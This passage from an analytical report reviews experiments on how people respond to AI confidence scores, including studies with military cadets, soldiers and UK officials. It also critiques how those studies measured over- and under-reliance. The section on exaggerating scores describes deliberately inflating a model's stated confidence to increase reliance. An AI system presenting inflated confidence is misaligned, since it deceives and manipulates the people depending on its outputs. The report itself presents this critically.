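People's ratings of usefulness depended more on the advice's confidence level than on whether that level was justified. Ratings differed by 0.61 points between high- and low-confidence advice, but by only 0.12 between calibrated and miscalibrated advice. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed the miscalibration without being told about it, though some participants may simply have recognized correct answers when they read them. An intelligence service that asked its analysts which outputs were useful might mostly learn which ones had high confidence scores.

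### Ordinary miscalibration

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 participants to identify, with an AI's help, whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but the researchers set its average confidence score at 60%, 70% or 80%.

| Average score | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy | Noticed that the scores were too low or too high |
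|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points | Not applicable |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

An average error of ten percentage points in either direction removed about 40% or more of the benefit, yet the three groups reported similar trust.

People alone identify about 65% of these photographs, so the middle group's gain of 11.9 points would bring its accuracy to about 77%, higher than the AI's. But the study had no group that saw advice without a score, so the score may not have caused the gain. The well-calibrated AI's scores also matched its accuracy only on average, so answers scored at 80% were not necessarily right 80% of the time.

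In a second experiment, the researchers told 126 other people beforehand whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during ten practice tasks. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. People with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often than in the first experiment but rejected right advice more often, and their gain in accuracy, 8.0 points, was not significantly different. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its scores, although the answers were just as accurate. Warning analysts that a tool's scores are too high could have the same effect unless they also learn how accurate the tool is and how to correct the scores.

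Practice with feedback can work better. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people each judge whether 50 AI answers were right, using only the AI's confidence score, and told them after each judgement whether the AI was right. With an overconfident AI, people were right 55% of the time in the first ten judgements and 87% in the last ten. With a well-calibrated AI, they went from 62% to 86%, so practice made up for the miscalibration.

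Li and Steyvers describe how people interpret a score with this equation:

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)]

Here c is the stated score, v is the person's belief that the answer is right, b is their general trust in the AI, and w is their sensitivity to changes in the score. Before any feedback, b averaged about 0.60 and w about 0.69. A person with those values would treat a score of 30% as about 50%, 50% as about 65%, and 87% as 87%. After each round, the person adjusts b and w in proportion to how wrong they were.

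Participants found it much harder to learn the pattern when the scores were reversed, so that a high score meant a wrong answer, and 44% failed to learn it.

The conditions were also far better than an analyst could expect. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone using them perfectly would have been right 97% of the time, and users got immediate feedback. An imagery specialist may not learn for months, if ever, whether a vehicle was a launcher.

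### The role of self-confidence

People weigh a tool's confidence against their own. In a smaller experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students gave an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. When the two answers differed, students who had rated their confidence at 1 took the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those who had rated it at 5. Relying on their own confidence in this way is sensible only if confident people are more often right.

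People's confidence in their answers can also change separately from their accuracy. In the same experiment, seeing the AI's answer raised the students' accuracy from 37% to 50% but left their confidence about the same. An explanation then raised their confidence without making them more accurate. Sun reports that in the fact-checking experiment described earlier, people were only slightly surer of their decisions when the AI's verdict was right than when it was wrong.

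Self-confidence also makes reliance harder to measure. Papantonis and Belle (2023) point out in *Why not both?* that someone who uses only their own knowledge may agree with a model by coincidence. If a specialist accepts 90% of a tool's boxes, the service can't tell from that figure how many the specialist would have labelled the same way unaided.

A tool's stated confidence can change how confident people are in their own judgments. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted incomes alone, then with an AI, then alone again, with 40 cases in each stage. Their self-confidence moved towards the AI's stated confidence and stayed closer to it when they worked alone again. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced the effect.

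In an intelligence service, an all-source analyst may treat a specialist's opinion and a tool's score as two separate pieces of evidence. If a year of seeing high scores has made the specialist more confident but no more accurate, the analyst will give the specialist's opinion too much weight. Asking specialists for their estimate before they see the score would help, but it would not remove overconfidence that persists when the tool is absent.

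### Matching scores to the person's confidence

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that even a perfectly calibrated confidence score can mislead a rational user. The proof assumes that a rational person who would act at one level of confidence would also act if the tool's confidence or their own were higher. In some situations, no policy that follows this rule gives the best results.

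The problem is that calibration holds on average across all users and all levels of self-confidence. The following invented example covers 200 vehicles.

| Specialist's own confidence that it is a launcher | Tool's launcher score | Vehicles | Launchers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.6 | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| High | 0.4 | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Low | 0.6 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Low | 0.4 | 80 | 24 | 30% |

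The tool is perfectly calibrated, because 60 of the 100 vehicles it scores 0.6 are launchers, and so are 40 of the 100 it scores 0.4. The specialist's confidence is also a good guide. But among vehicles about which the specialist is equally confident, those with the lower score are more likely to be launchers. This could happen if the army hides its real launchers under netting that lowers the tool's score.

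Suppose an officer should act only if the chance of a launcher is at least 75%. When the specialist is confident, the right choice is to act if the tool's score is 0.4 but not if it is 0.6. Nobody would do this without a detailed record of past cases.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score aligned with a person's confidence if such reversals never happen. Write a for the tool's score and h for the person's own confidence. Then

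P(launcher | a, h) ≤ P(launcher | a′, h′) whenever a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′.

Developers can do this by calibrating the score separately for each level of the person's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the tool would first ask how confident the specialist was. It would then show 0.7 and 0.8 instead of 0.6 and 0.4 to a confident specialist, and 0.2 and 0.3 to a doubtful one, so that a higher score would always be a better reason to act.

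Alignment prevents contradictions, but it does not make a score informative, and neither does calibration. The method also needs enough past cases with known outcomes at every level of confidence, and intelligence services often lack such cases. If people's self-confidence drifts towards the tool's, developers would have to repeat the calibration.

The evidence that alignment improves decisions is mixed. When Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez re-analysed data from four tasks, people with AI help did better than the AI alone only in the task with the best alignment. But the tasks also differed in other ways.

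Their follow-up, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), used a card game with 703 participants. A computer drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the drawn card, saw a perfectly calibrated AI's confidence that it was red, and guessed again. The researchers varied the alignment by choosing which cards people saw. When their first guess was not the best one, participants in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points.

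This large difference may have little to do with the scores. In the poorly aligned group, the researchers picked cards that misled people in the same direction as the AI, so people and the AI made the same mistakes, as Specialist A and the tool did. Another comparison is more relevant to developers because people saw similar cards and only the scores changed. In that comparison, recalibrating the scores to people's confidence raised the share of best guesses by only about two percentage points. The researchers expect better recalibration to have a larger effect. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds that, in theory, perfect alignment makes the best policy faster to learn.

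### Exaggerating the score

If people too often ignore good advice from an AI tool, a developer could make the tool show more confidence than its accuracy justifies. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and predicting incomes. In their initial data, people adjusted their answers on only about half of the questions after seeing advice, although the advice was right more often than they were.

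The researchers trained a model of how people respond to advice and used it to find the most helpful distortion. Their formula changes the odds that the advice is right:

odds shown = e^β × (calibrated odds)^α

Adjusting α and β never changes the recommended answer. With α = 1 and β = 0, the score also stays the same. With α = 1 and β = 1 (values chosen only for illustration), the odds rise by a factor of 2.7, so 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 96%.

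About 50 Americans then did each task, some with the original scores and some with exaggerated ones. Exaggeration increased accuracy on nearly all the tasks. When the researchers repeated two of the tasks in the UK, final accuracy with exaggerated scores was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities.

This result depends heavily on how accurate the advice is. In the painting task, the advice was right 90% of the time and people working alone were right 64% of the time, so almost anything that made people follow the advice would have improved their decisions. In Li and colleagues' experiment with city photographs, the AI was only about five percentage points more accurate than people, and overconfident scores reduced the benefit. Exaggerating confidence would do the most harm on unfamiliar data, where a tool's scores may already be too high.

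Fregosi and colleagues object to exaggerating confidence because misplaced confidence makes people accept wrong advice and reject correct advice, which could be dangerous when the stakes are high. Their data support only the first part of this objection, because the correct advice that people rejected in their study had a confidence label that was too low, whereas exaggeration raises scores.

The benefit might also fade. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave participants no feedback and did not study how their behaviour changed over time. Li and Steyvers' participants learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 rounds. Specialists who found that a tool routinely overstated its confidence might stop believing it altogether.

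Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use. Li and colleagues add that someone with an interest in the outcome could use the same technique to manipulate people. For example, a vendor might want analysts to use its tool more.

In intelligence work, the score may also reach people other than the one it was meant to influence. If an all-source analyst combines an exaggerated 96% with an intercepted call, the final probability will be too high. The tool could show the specialist the exaggerated score and put the calibrated one in the report, but the specialist and the analyst would then disagree about a detection without knowing why.

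## Experiments with military and intelligence personnel

Most participants in the experiments so far had little at stake, whereas soldiers and intelligence staff can get people killed by trusting a machine too much or too little. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe two accidents in 2003 in which three people died, partly because the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems failed and partly because the usual practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

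Experiments with military personnel have produced conflicting results about which mistake is more likely. The way researchers counted explains some of the conflict, but not all of it.

### Identifying aircraft at West Point

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university. These people came from an earlier survey by Horowitz and Kahn, which had put about 9,000 adults in nine countries through the same experiment.

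Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy by checking its wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape against a guide. They began with five untimed practice rounds with feedback. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could see only part of the aircraft. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

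After most answers, participants received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly chose which adviser appeared, whether its advice was right, and whether to present it as what they called a high-confidence or low-confidence adviser.

These names are misleading, because no adviser gave a confidence level for any individual aircraft. Participants read that a high-confidence adviser "has undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions", and that a low-confidence adviser was "still undergoing testing and being trained". Each adviser's description was the same for every aircraft.

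Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while this description made almost no difference to a matched sample of the public. However, the switching rates Kahn and colleagues report for this comparison are about half the overall rates in their descriptive tables.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate, high-confidence adviser | 0.085 | 0.117 |
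| Switching rate, low-confidence adviser | 0.046 | 0.114 |
| Sum of the two | 0.131 | 0.231 |
| Overall switching rate in the descriptive tables | 0.14 | 0.23 |

An overall rate should lie between the rates for the two kinds of advice, but here it is close to their sum. This would happen if the researchers divided the switches after each kind of advice by all the rounds with advice, instead of by the half that had that kind. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If this is the reason, the correct rates would be about 17% for cadets after high-confidence advice and 9% after low-confidence advice, and about 23% for the public after either. The contrast between the groups is the same in both sets of figures.

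The cadets' response was sensible because well-tested advisers are normally better. It could not help them in this experiment, since the researchers had made the well-tested advisers wrong as often as the others.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reported that cadets were more likely to assess AI output by looking at "the tool's own confidence indicators", but the tool had none. The article also called the adviser a chatbot, though participants read only that it was an AI algorithm.

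A statement that testers have thoroughly checked an image tool applies equally to every box the tool draws, so it can help a specialist decide how far to trust the tool but not which boxes to check. Scores for individual boxes, such as 0.87 for one and 0.55 for another, can help the specialist choose which to check. In intelligence assessment terms, the cadets were responding to something closer to analytic confidence than to likelihood. Their result suggests that future officers would use a note such as "nobody has tested this tool on this sensor", but it provides no evidence about how they would read a percentage.

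### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Kahn and colleagues measured mistakes in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough to check the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer that the AI advised | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
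| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second row understate over-reliance because they appear to be shares of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right and over-reliance was impossible. The last row is the better measure because it comes from a statistical model that used only the rounds with wrong advice. On both measures, over-reliance was less than half as common among the cadets.

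Kahn and colleagues conclude that people were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The third row appears to support this, with both groups far more prone to under-reliance than to over-reliance, but the totals suggest that the row includes many rounds in which the person had nothing to correct.

The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, and about 45% of these came with AI advice, which makes about 1,580 rounds. The table's total is 1,592, so it seems to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If the AI was right in half of the 1,592 rounds, participants kept their answer in about nine out of ten rounds with correct advice. In many of those rounds, their first answer was presumably already right. A fair measure of under-reliance would include only the rounds in which the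 person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, but the published percentages do not separate these.

The over-reliance figures have a similar flaw, but correcting it would widen the gap between the groups. Wrong advice can do harm only if the person's first answer was right. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, so cadets had more right answers to lose. If accuracy in the easier rounds was similar, wrong AI advice overturned about 11% of the cadets' right answers and about 35% of the public's. These figures are rough because time limits probably made the real rounds harder.

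An accuracy of 52% is barely better than guessing between two answers. Many members of the public therefore had little knowledge of their own to set against the advice, and no strong reason to reject it. This does not appear to explain the whole difference between the groups, because the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 61% lower after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice accuracy, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

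The experiment also tested only one form of over-reliance. It could not measure how often people miss a target because a tool did not flag it, since participants who received no advice could not revise their answers. Such omissions might be the more common problem for a specialist who looks only where the image tool has drawn a box.

### Does training explain the difference?

The study compared people at a military academy with people outside one, and the two groups differed in many other ways. It did not train anyone, or compare cadets who had taken a course on AI with cadets who had not, so it did not test the claim in Defense One's headline that cadets "can be trained" to evaluate AI better.

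The academy selects its students, and all of them expect to become officers. The course director emailed 529 cadets, and 45% volunteered to take part, earning a small amount of course credit. The public group came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. But the experiment also tested whether people follow an AI's advice, and many people's experience of AI changed greatly in those three years.

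The cadets scored almost twice as high as the public on a short quiz about AI, but this did not explain why they were less likely to follow wrong advice. In the statistical model, people with more knowledge and experience of AI were no less likely to follow it. The same was true of people with more positive or negative attitudes to AI. The cadets may have benefited from practice at making decisions under pressure, or they may simply have taken the task more seriously.

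The larger survey by Horowitz and Kahn had suggested that knowledge matters in a more complicated way. They combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot use it appropriately.

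However, switching is a poor measure of appropriate use because the advice could be right or wrong. The fall from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people avoided more bad advice, ignored more good advice, or both. Also, only 25 of the 9,016 respondents reached the top of the scale by answering both knowledge questions completely correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

Describing the AI as well tested raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points in the survey's full sample, compared with about eight points among the cadets. People switched most often for a human when advisers were well tested, but more often for an AI when advisers were still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an inexperienced person. If so, labeling a new image tool "still under test" may warn staff less strongly than its developers intend.

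Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on both studies, told Defense One that the results suggest training to reduce over-reliance "could be effective", but that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military today. To find out whether a course works, researchers would need to assign some cadets to it at random and test everyone afterwards. They would also need to measure under-reliance properly, because a course that only made officers suspicious of AI would reduce over-reliance too.

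### Approving air strikes

Identifying an aircraft in a survey harms no one, even hypothetically. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, put military personnel in a situation closer to the one that worries critics of AI targeting. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI system that a military uses to recommend targets. They then ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

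Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler write in *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* that a key question of their project was whether military personnel would defer to AI because it seems objective, or prefer human assessments because of AI's limits and doubts about who is accountable.

Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. One of the researchers summarises these results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026). According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the second experiment provided three points of source data for each strike.

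Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions a certainty figure in the interface, so the study is evidence about explanations and does not support claims about how soldiers respond to confidence scores.

A small, constant difference in trust could produce the larger gap at high collateral damage, even if officers have no special fear of machines when lives are at stake. Suppose an officer thinks that human reports of this kind are right 96% of the time and AI reports are right 90% of the time. If a strike would endanger few civilians, the officer might require a probability of 80% and approve it based on either report. If it would endanger many, the officer might require 95% and approve it based only on the human report. Details that raised the officer's trust in the AI to 96% would then close the gap. These figures are invented, and officers don't calculate this way, but the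 example shows that the gap can widen without trust falling as the stakes rise.

Whether the preference for human information was a mistake depends on which source was more accurate. Reluctance to approve the AI's strikes is under-reliance only if its recommendations deserved more trust, and an explanation that leads officers to approve more strikes is an improvement only if the additional targets are genuine. According to the abstract, explanations promoted more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations, but in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people who read explanations were less likely to open all the source documents.

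Shereshevsky reports that the study found no evidence of automation bias but urges caution because the findings come from a single study. The comparison with human officers is another reason for caution. If soldiers approved 40 of 100 mistaken targets from human officers and 30 of 100 from an AI, they would show a preference for humans but still be over-relying on the AI.

Experiments also leave out much of the pressure on a real targeting unit. Survey participants have no commander asking for more targets, whereas Israeli officers reportedly did when the army ran short of targets in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing orders could also require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who obeyed such an order would over-rely on the tool even without a personal bias towards machines.

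Officers who are more cautious about each strike may still approve more strikes overall. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. If officers approved only half as large a share of the AI's targets, they would still approve about 90 times as many.

### Deciding whether to shoot

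An Australian study found neither over-reliance nor under-reliance among 81 officer cadets, most of them in their third year at the Australian Defence Force Academy. In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 54 cadets in one round of experiments and 27 in another. They reported the results in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*.

Cadets watched short films in which a stranger approached or walked past a member of their own side. They played a gunner 500 metres away and could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking. The stranger might be carrying a rifle or a camera in some films, and a gun or a phone in others. The films had either no labels or correct or incorrect text labels like those of a commercial image-recognition tool. The rules of engagement determined whether shooting was correct.

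Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a significant effect on the cadets' decisions. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues limit this conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people are confident about what they can see. They say it should temper some of the fears and hopes about such tools.

Part of the explanation may be that the labels could not establish hostile intent. The cadets had orders to fire only after positively identifying such intent, and they had been told in their briefing that civilians in the area carried weapons, so even a correct label on a rifle would not show whether its owner was hostile. An all-source analyst faces a similar problem when an image tool identifies a launcher and a minister wants to know whether the country is preparing to attack.

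With only 81 participants, the study could also easily have missed a modest effect of wrong labels, and in a real unit even a modest increase in wrongful shootings would matter. The researchers varied whether a label was present and correct, but not the tool's confidence, so the study does not show whether cadets would have paid more attention to a label marked 99%.

### Analysing a chemical attack

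Intelligence analysts usually weigh written reports and rarely decide in seconds. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tool on this kind of work with 29 German soldiers aged 20 to 33. The soldiers came from a master's programme in intelligence and security studies and were not yet expert analysts.

The soldiers had 30 minutes and 50 news articles, some in Russian, Arabic or Persian, about the poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. About a third of the articles were directly useful. Another third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas" but were unrelated to it. Fourteen soldiers used a tool called deepCOM, which answered questions with references to its sources, summarised articles and highlighted names, places and dates. The other 15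 had the same screen with an ordinary keyword search instead.

The soldiers answered factual and analytical questions, then judged how likely various statements were. Seven experienced military analysts had done the same tasks without the AI functions or a time limit, taking 3 hours and 49 minutes on average. Nitzl and colleagues used the analysts' answers as the standard.

| | With AI | Without AI | p |
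|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the questions | 18.2 | 11.5 | 0.007 |
| Distance from the experts' probabilities | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.047 |
| Distance from the experts' confidence ratings | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The soldiers with AI gave better answers, and their probability judgements were somewhat closer to the experts'. For example, almost all the experts judged it "highly unlikely" that the gas was something other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. The AI group mostly agreed, while the group without AI rated it "unlikely" on average.

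The tool helped most with questions that had short factual answers, such as how many people were injured, and made no significant difference to questions that required an argument. Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the benefit shrinks as the information becomes more complex and ambiguous. This is plausible, but two of the three sets of questions where AI made no clear difference came near the end of the task, when both groups were running out of time.

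The tool helped less experienced people reach the same judgements as the seven experts in a fraction of the time, but the experts' shared view could be mistaken. Governments disagreed about how the gas had been released.

The soldiers used NATO's official scales, which differ from those of the UK and the United States. NATO's "likely" runs from 60% to 90%, so the image tool's score of 0.87 would be "likely" on NATO's scale but "highly likely" on the UK's. The soldiers also rated their analytic confidence as high, moderate or low.

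The AI group did not report more confidence than the other group. Nitzl and colleagues had expected better analysis to increase confidence, and suggest that both groups worried about articles they had not had time to read. But confidence arguably should have stayed about the same, because both groups had the same 50 articles, and an AI summary does not make a news report more reliable or add an independent source. Unlike many participants in other experiments, these soldiers did not become more confident without good reason after AI help.

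The experts were more confident than the soldiers in either group, averaging 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.0. They had time to read everything, but they may also have applied the scale loosely. NATO's definition of high confidence mentions evidence from several means of collection, but everyone in this exercise had only published news.

The experiment by Nitzl and colleagues cannot measure over-reliance, because they did not plant wrong answers in the tool or count how often soldiers accepted its mistakes. However, three participants said they had planned to use the name-highlighting function to find relevant articles but gave up because of problems such as people being labelled as places. These errors were easy to spot. It would be harder to notice that an automatic summary had left out an important qualification, and the soldiers rated summaries as the most suitable of the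 three AI functions.

A tool that answers questions about 50 articles also has no obvious score to display, unlike one that labels vehicles. Researchers could learn more by asking analysts directly how they interpret such information, as Dreslin and Baweja planned to do.

### Why the results differ

These studies are less contradictory than their headlines, because they compared AI advice with different things.

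| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | People's answers with the right answer, after right or wrong advice | Cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the public |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Strikes recommended by AI with strikes recommended by human officers | Less willingness to approve the AI's strikes, until participants saw more detail |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Decisions with right, wrong and no labels | No significant difference |
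| Nitzl and colleagues | Soldiers with and without AI, judged against experts | Better answers with AI and similar confidence |

Only the first and third studies could have shown people making errors because they followed an AI. The Israeli study measured whom people preferred to hear from, and the German one measured whether a tool was useful. The four results are compatible, since the same officer could distrust AI recommendations more than human ones, sometimes accept a wrong identification, ignore labels on plainly visible things, and write better reports with an AI search tool.

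How well people can judge for themselves seems to explain much of the remaining difference. The Australian cadets had a good view of the stranger and ignored the labels. In the aircraft survey, people switched more often in the harder rounds, and about one percentage point less often for each practice round they had got right. The American soldiers in Gardony and colleagues' virtual street trusted the AI more when they could not see well. A specialist looking at a clear photograph of a launcher may therefore pay little attention to the tool's score, but rely on it heavily when there is cloud. Cloud is also one of the conditions in which Lehmann and colleagues found that a tool's scores can be far too high.

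The Israeli results are consistent with high stakes making people more cautious about striking, which is different from being cautious about AI. An officer worried about civilians might readily follow an AI tool that advised against a strike because it had identified a school. The published summaries describe only recommendations to attack, so they cannot show whether participants were reluctant to follow AI or reluctant to attack.

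The studies also gave people different kinds of information about the AI's reliability. West Point cadets read one sentence about how thorough the AI's testing had been, and Israeli personnel in the second experiment saw some of the data behind a recommendation. Participants in the puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues saw a confidence level on every answer, which they tended to follow whether or not it was justified. An officer who has learned to ask how well a tool was tested has not necessarily learned to question the confidence score shown with an individual result.

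## UK research on presenting AI-derived intelligence to senior officials

Ministers and senior officials usually see an AI system's advice inside a finished assessment, after analysts have weighed it against other evidence, whereas most of the soldiers and cadets in these experiments saw it directly. In April 2024, Hughes and colleagues published the main public study of how such senior readers respond. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, commissioned it from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

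Over seven months the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an invented crisis.

### The election exercise

Sixteen senior officials from across government took part in the exercise, which concerned the security of an election. They received assessments based on the technically plausible outputs of a fictional machine learning classifier. The researchers wanted to know how much technical detail officials need before they will trust AI-derived intelligence in a high-stakes decision.

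The officials scrutinised the AI's findings much more closely than they usually scrutinise other sources. All were uncomfortable with a model whose workings nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroborating evidence they could follow. A minority also wanted to know how the system had performed in the past and how its developers had trained and evaluated it.

Officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to work out their causes. They thought its findings could trigger an investigation and guide further collection, but could not justify high-stakes action on their own. For example, if a tool found 400 accounts that had posted the same false claim about polling stations within an hour, an official could accept that finding and still doubt that a foreign government was responsible.

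That doubt is reasonable, but officials may not maintain it. CREST, a UK research centre that studies security threats, warns in *AI and senior managers* that when an output is unexplained, people fill the gap with their own beliefs and hunches. Even a simple graph can lead them to infer causes that the data do not support. An official who would reject an AI tool's claim about a foreign government might therefore reach the same conclusion on their own after seeing a graph of the 400 accounts.

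The exercise cannot show whether the officials were too sceptical, because the classifier had no track record to indicate how much trust it deserved, and no control group read the same findings attributed to a human source. Hughes and colleagues compared the officials' reactions with how officials normally treat intelligence. Israeli military personnel who saw both AI and human recommendations also preferred the human ones at first, but they were deciding on air strikes.

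A control group would have helped only if the exercise had been much larger. Suppose the researchers had split the 16 officials into two groups of eight, and six had acted on a human report in one group but only two on an AI report in the other. That difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.13). The officials also discussed the scenario together, so their views were not independent.

Another limit is that the study used only one scenario, and officials may be unusually cautious about anything that affects an election. They also knew that researchers were watching, and Hughes and colleagues warn that this may have changed their behaviour. The officials may have asked more questions than usual.

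Larger experiments are hard to arrange in this field. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from the UK's defence research laboratory, Dstl, describes the laboratory's attempts to measure whether AI helps analysts. Dstl found that few military staff were free to take part in controlled tests and that permission took a long time to get, so samples could be too small for statistically significant results.

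During the exercise, officials with technical expertise led the conversation, which excluded the others from parts of it. One participant, who admitted to knowing very little about AI, said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." A group like this might appear to have examined the evidence thoroughly when only two or three of its members had understood it.

### From many metrics to one rating

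Hughes and colleagues propose that technical detail should shrink as intelligence moves towards the decision-maker. They call this dimensionality reduction, a statistical term for summarising many variables in fewer. It has four steps:

1. The analyst receives several technical metrics, such as error rates, along with information about the model's origin and training data.
2. The analyst simplifies these into two measures, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency.
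3. The analyst combines the two into one "statistical confidence" rating, which conveys the overall uncertainty of the model's outputs.
4. The rating helps the analyst choose a term from the Probability Yardstick and write the statement that accompanies the AnCR, the UK's rating of analytic confidence.

The researchers argue that this fits current practice, because analysts already summarise many doubts about their sources in the Yardstick and the AnCR. They do not make clear whether decision-makers would also see the new rating, because they describe a single dimension for communicating uncertainty to decision-makers but also treat the rating as an input to those two frameworks.

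The second step can leave out the most important number. Suppose a tool searches 10,000 social media posts for the 100 that a foreign state wrote. It correctly flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all posts classified correctly | (90 + 9,405) / 10,000 | 95% |
| Recall: share of the foreign state's posts that the tool flagged | 90 / 100 | 90% |
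| Precision: share of flagged posts that the foreign state wrote | 90 / 585 | 15% |

An analyst assessing a flagged post needs the 15% figure. Hughes and colleagues want analysts to receive precision and recall, among other metrics, in the first step, but an analyst who kept only accuracy would know only that the tool is right 95% of the time. The researchers may be using "accuracy" loosely to cover all such measures. If so, guidance would have to specify which measure suits which output.

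"Historic consistency" also needs a definition. It could mean that the tool gives the same answer each time for the same input, or that its error rate has stayed steady over time. A tool that repeats its answers can still always be wrong. A good record on error rates is useful but may not last. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of machine learning models got worse over time as new data diverged from the training data. Some tools will have no record, and participants asked how assessment bodies could build credibility for a model that suits only one very specific task.

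CREST objects more broadly to relying on such measures. It describes consistency and reliability as internal to the AI system, and notes that external metrics are widely thought to matter more in analysis. It gives the example of a doctor who rejects an AI recommendation because the treatment would be dangerous, even though the recommendation is correct on the data the AI had. Similarly, an all-source analyst might dismiss a launcher detection from a consistent tool after learning that the site is a film set.

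### Does the rating mix likelihood and analytic confidence?

A tool's past accuracy affects how likely a new finding is to be true. The analyst has a firmer basis for estimating that likelihood if the tool's accuracy has been steady and well tested. The hypothetical tools below have different strengths but could plausibly receive the same rating.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that were right over the past year | 70% | 90% |
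| Range of monthly results | 68% to 72% | 60% to 100% |
| Statistical confidence | Moderate | Moderate |
| Likelihood of a new finding, judged by the yearly record | Likely | Highly likely |
| Main source of doubt | The tool is often wrong | The tool may be having a bad month |

An analyst who sees only a "moderate" rating cannot tell whether to write "likely" with high confidence or "highly likely" with low confidence. The rating therefore mixes likelihood with analytic confidence, even though the final assessment would report them separately.

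Using one rating in both frameworks also makes it easy to count the same doubt twice. For example, Tool B's "moderate" might lead an analyst to lower the likelihood from "highly likely" to "likely", and then to lower the AnCR from High to Moderate. A minister who sees both may lower the probability again.

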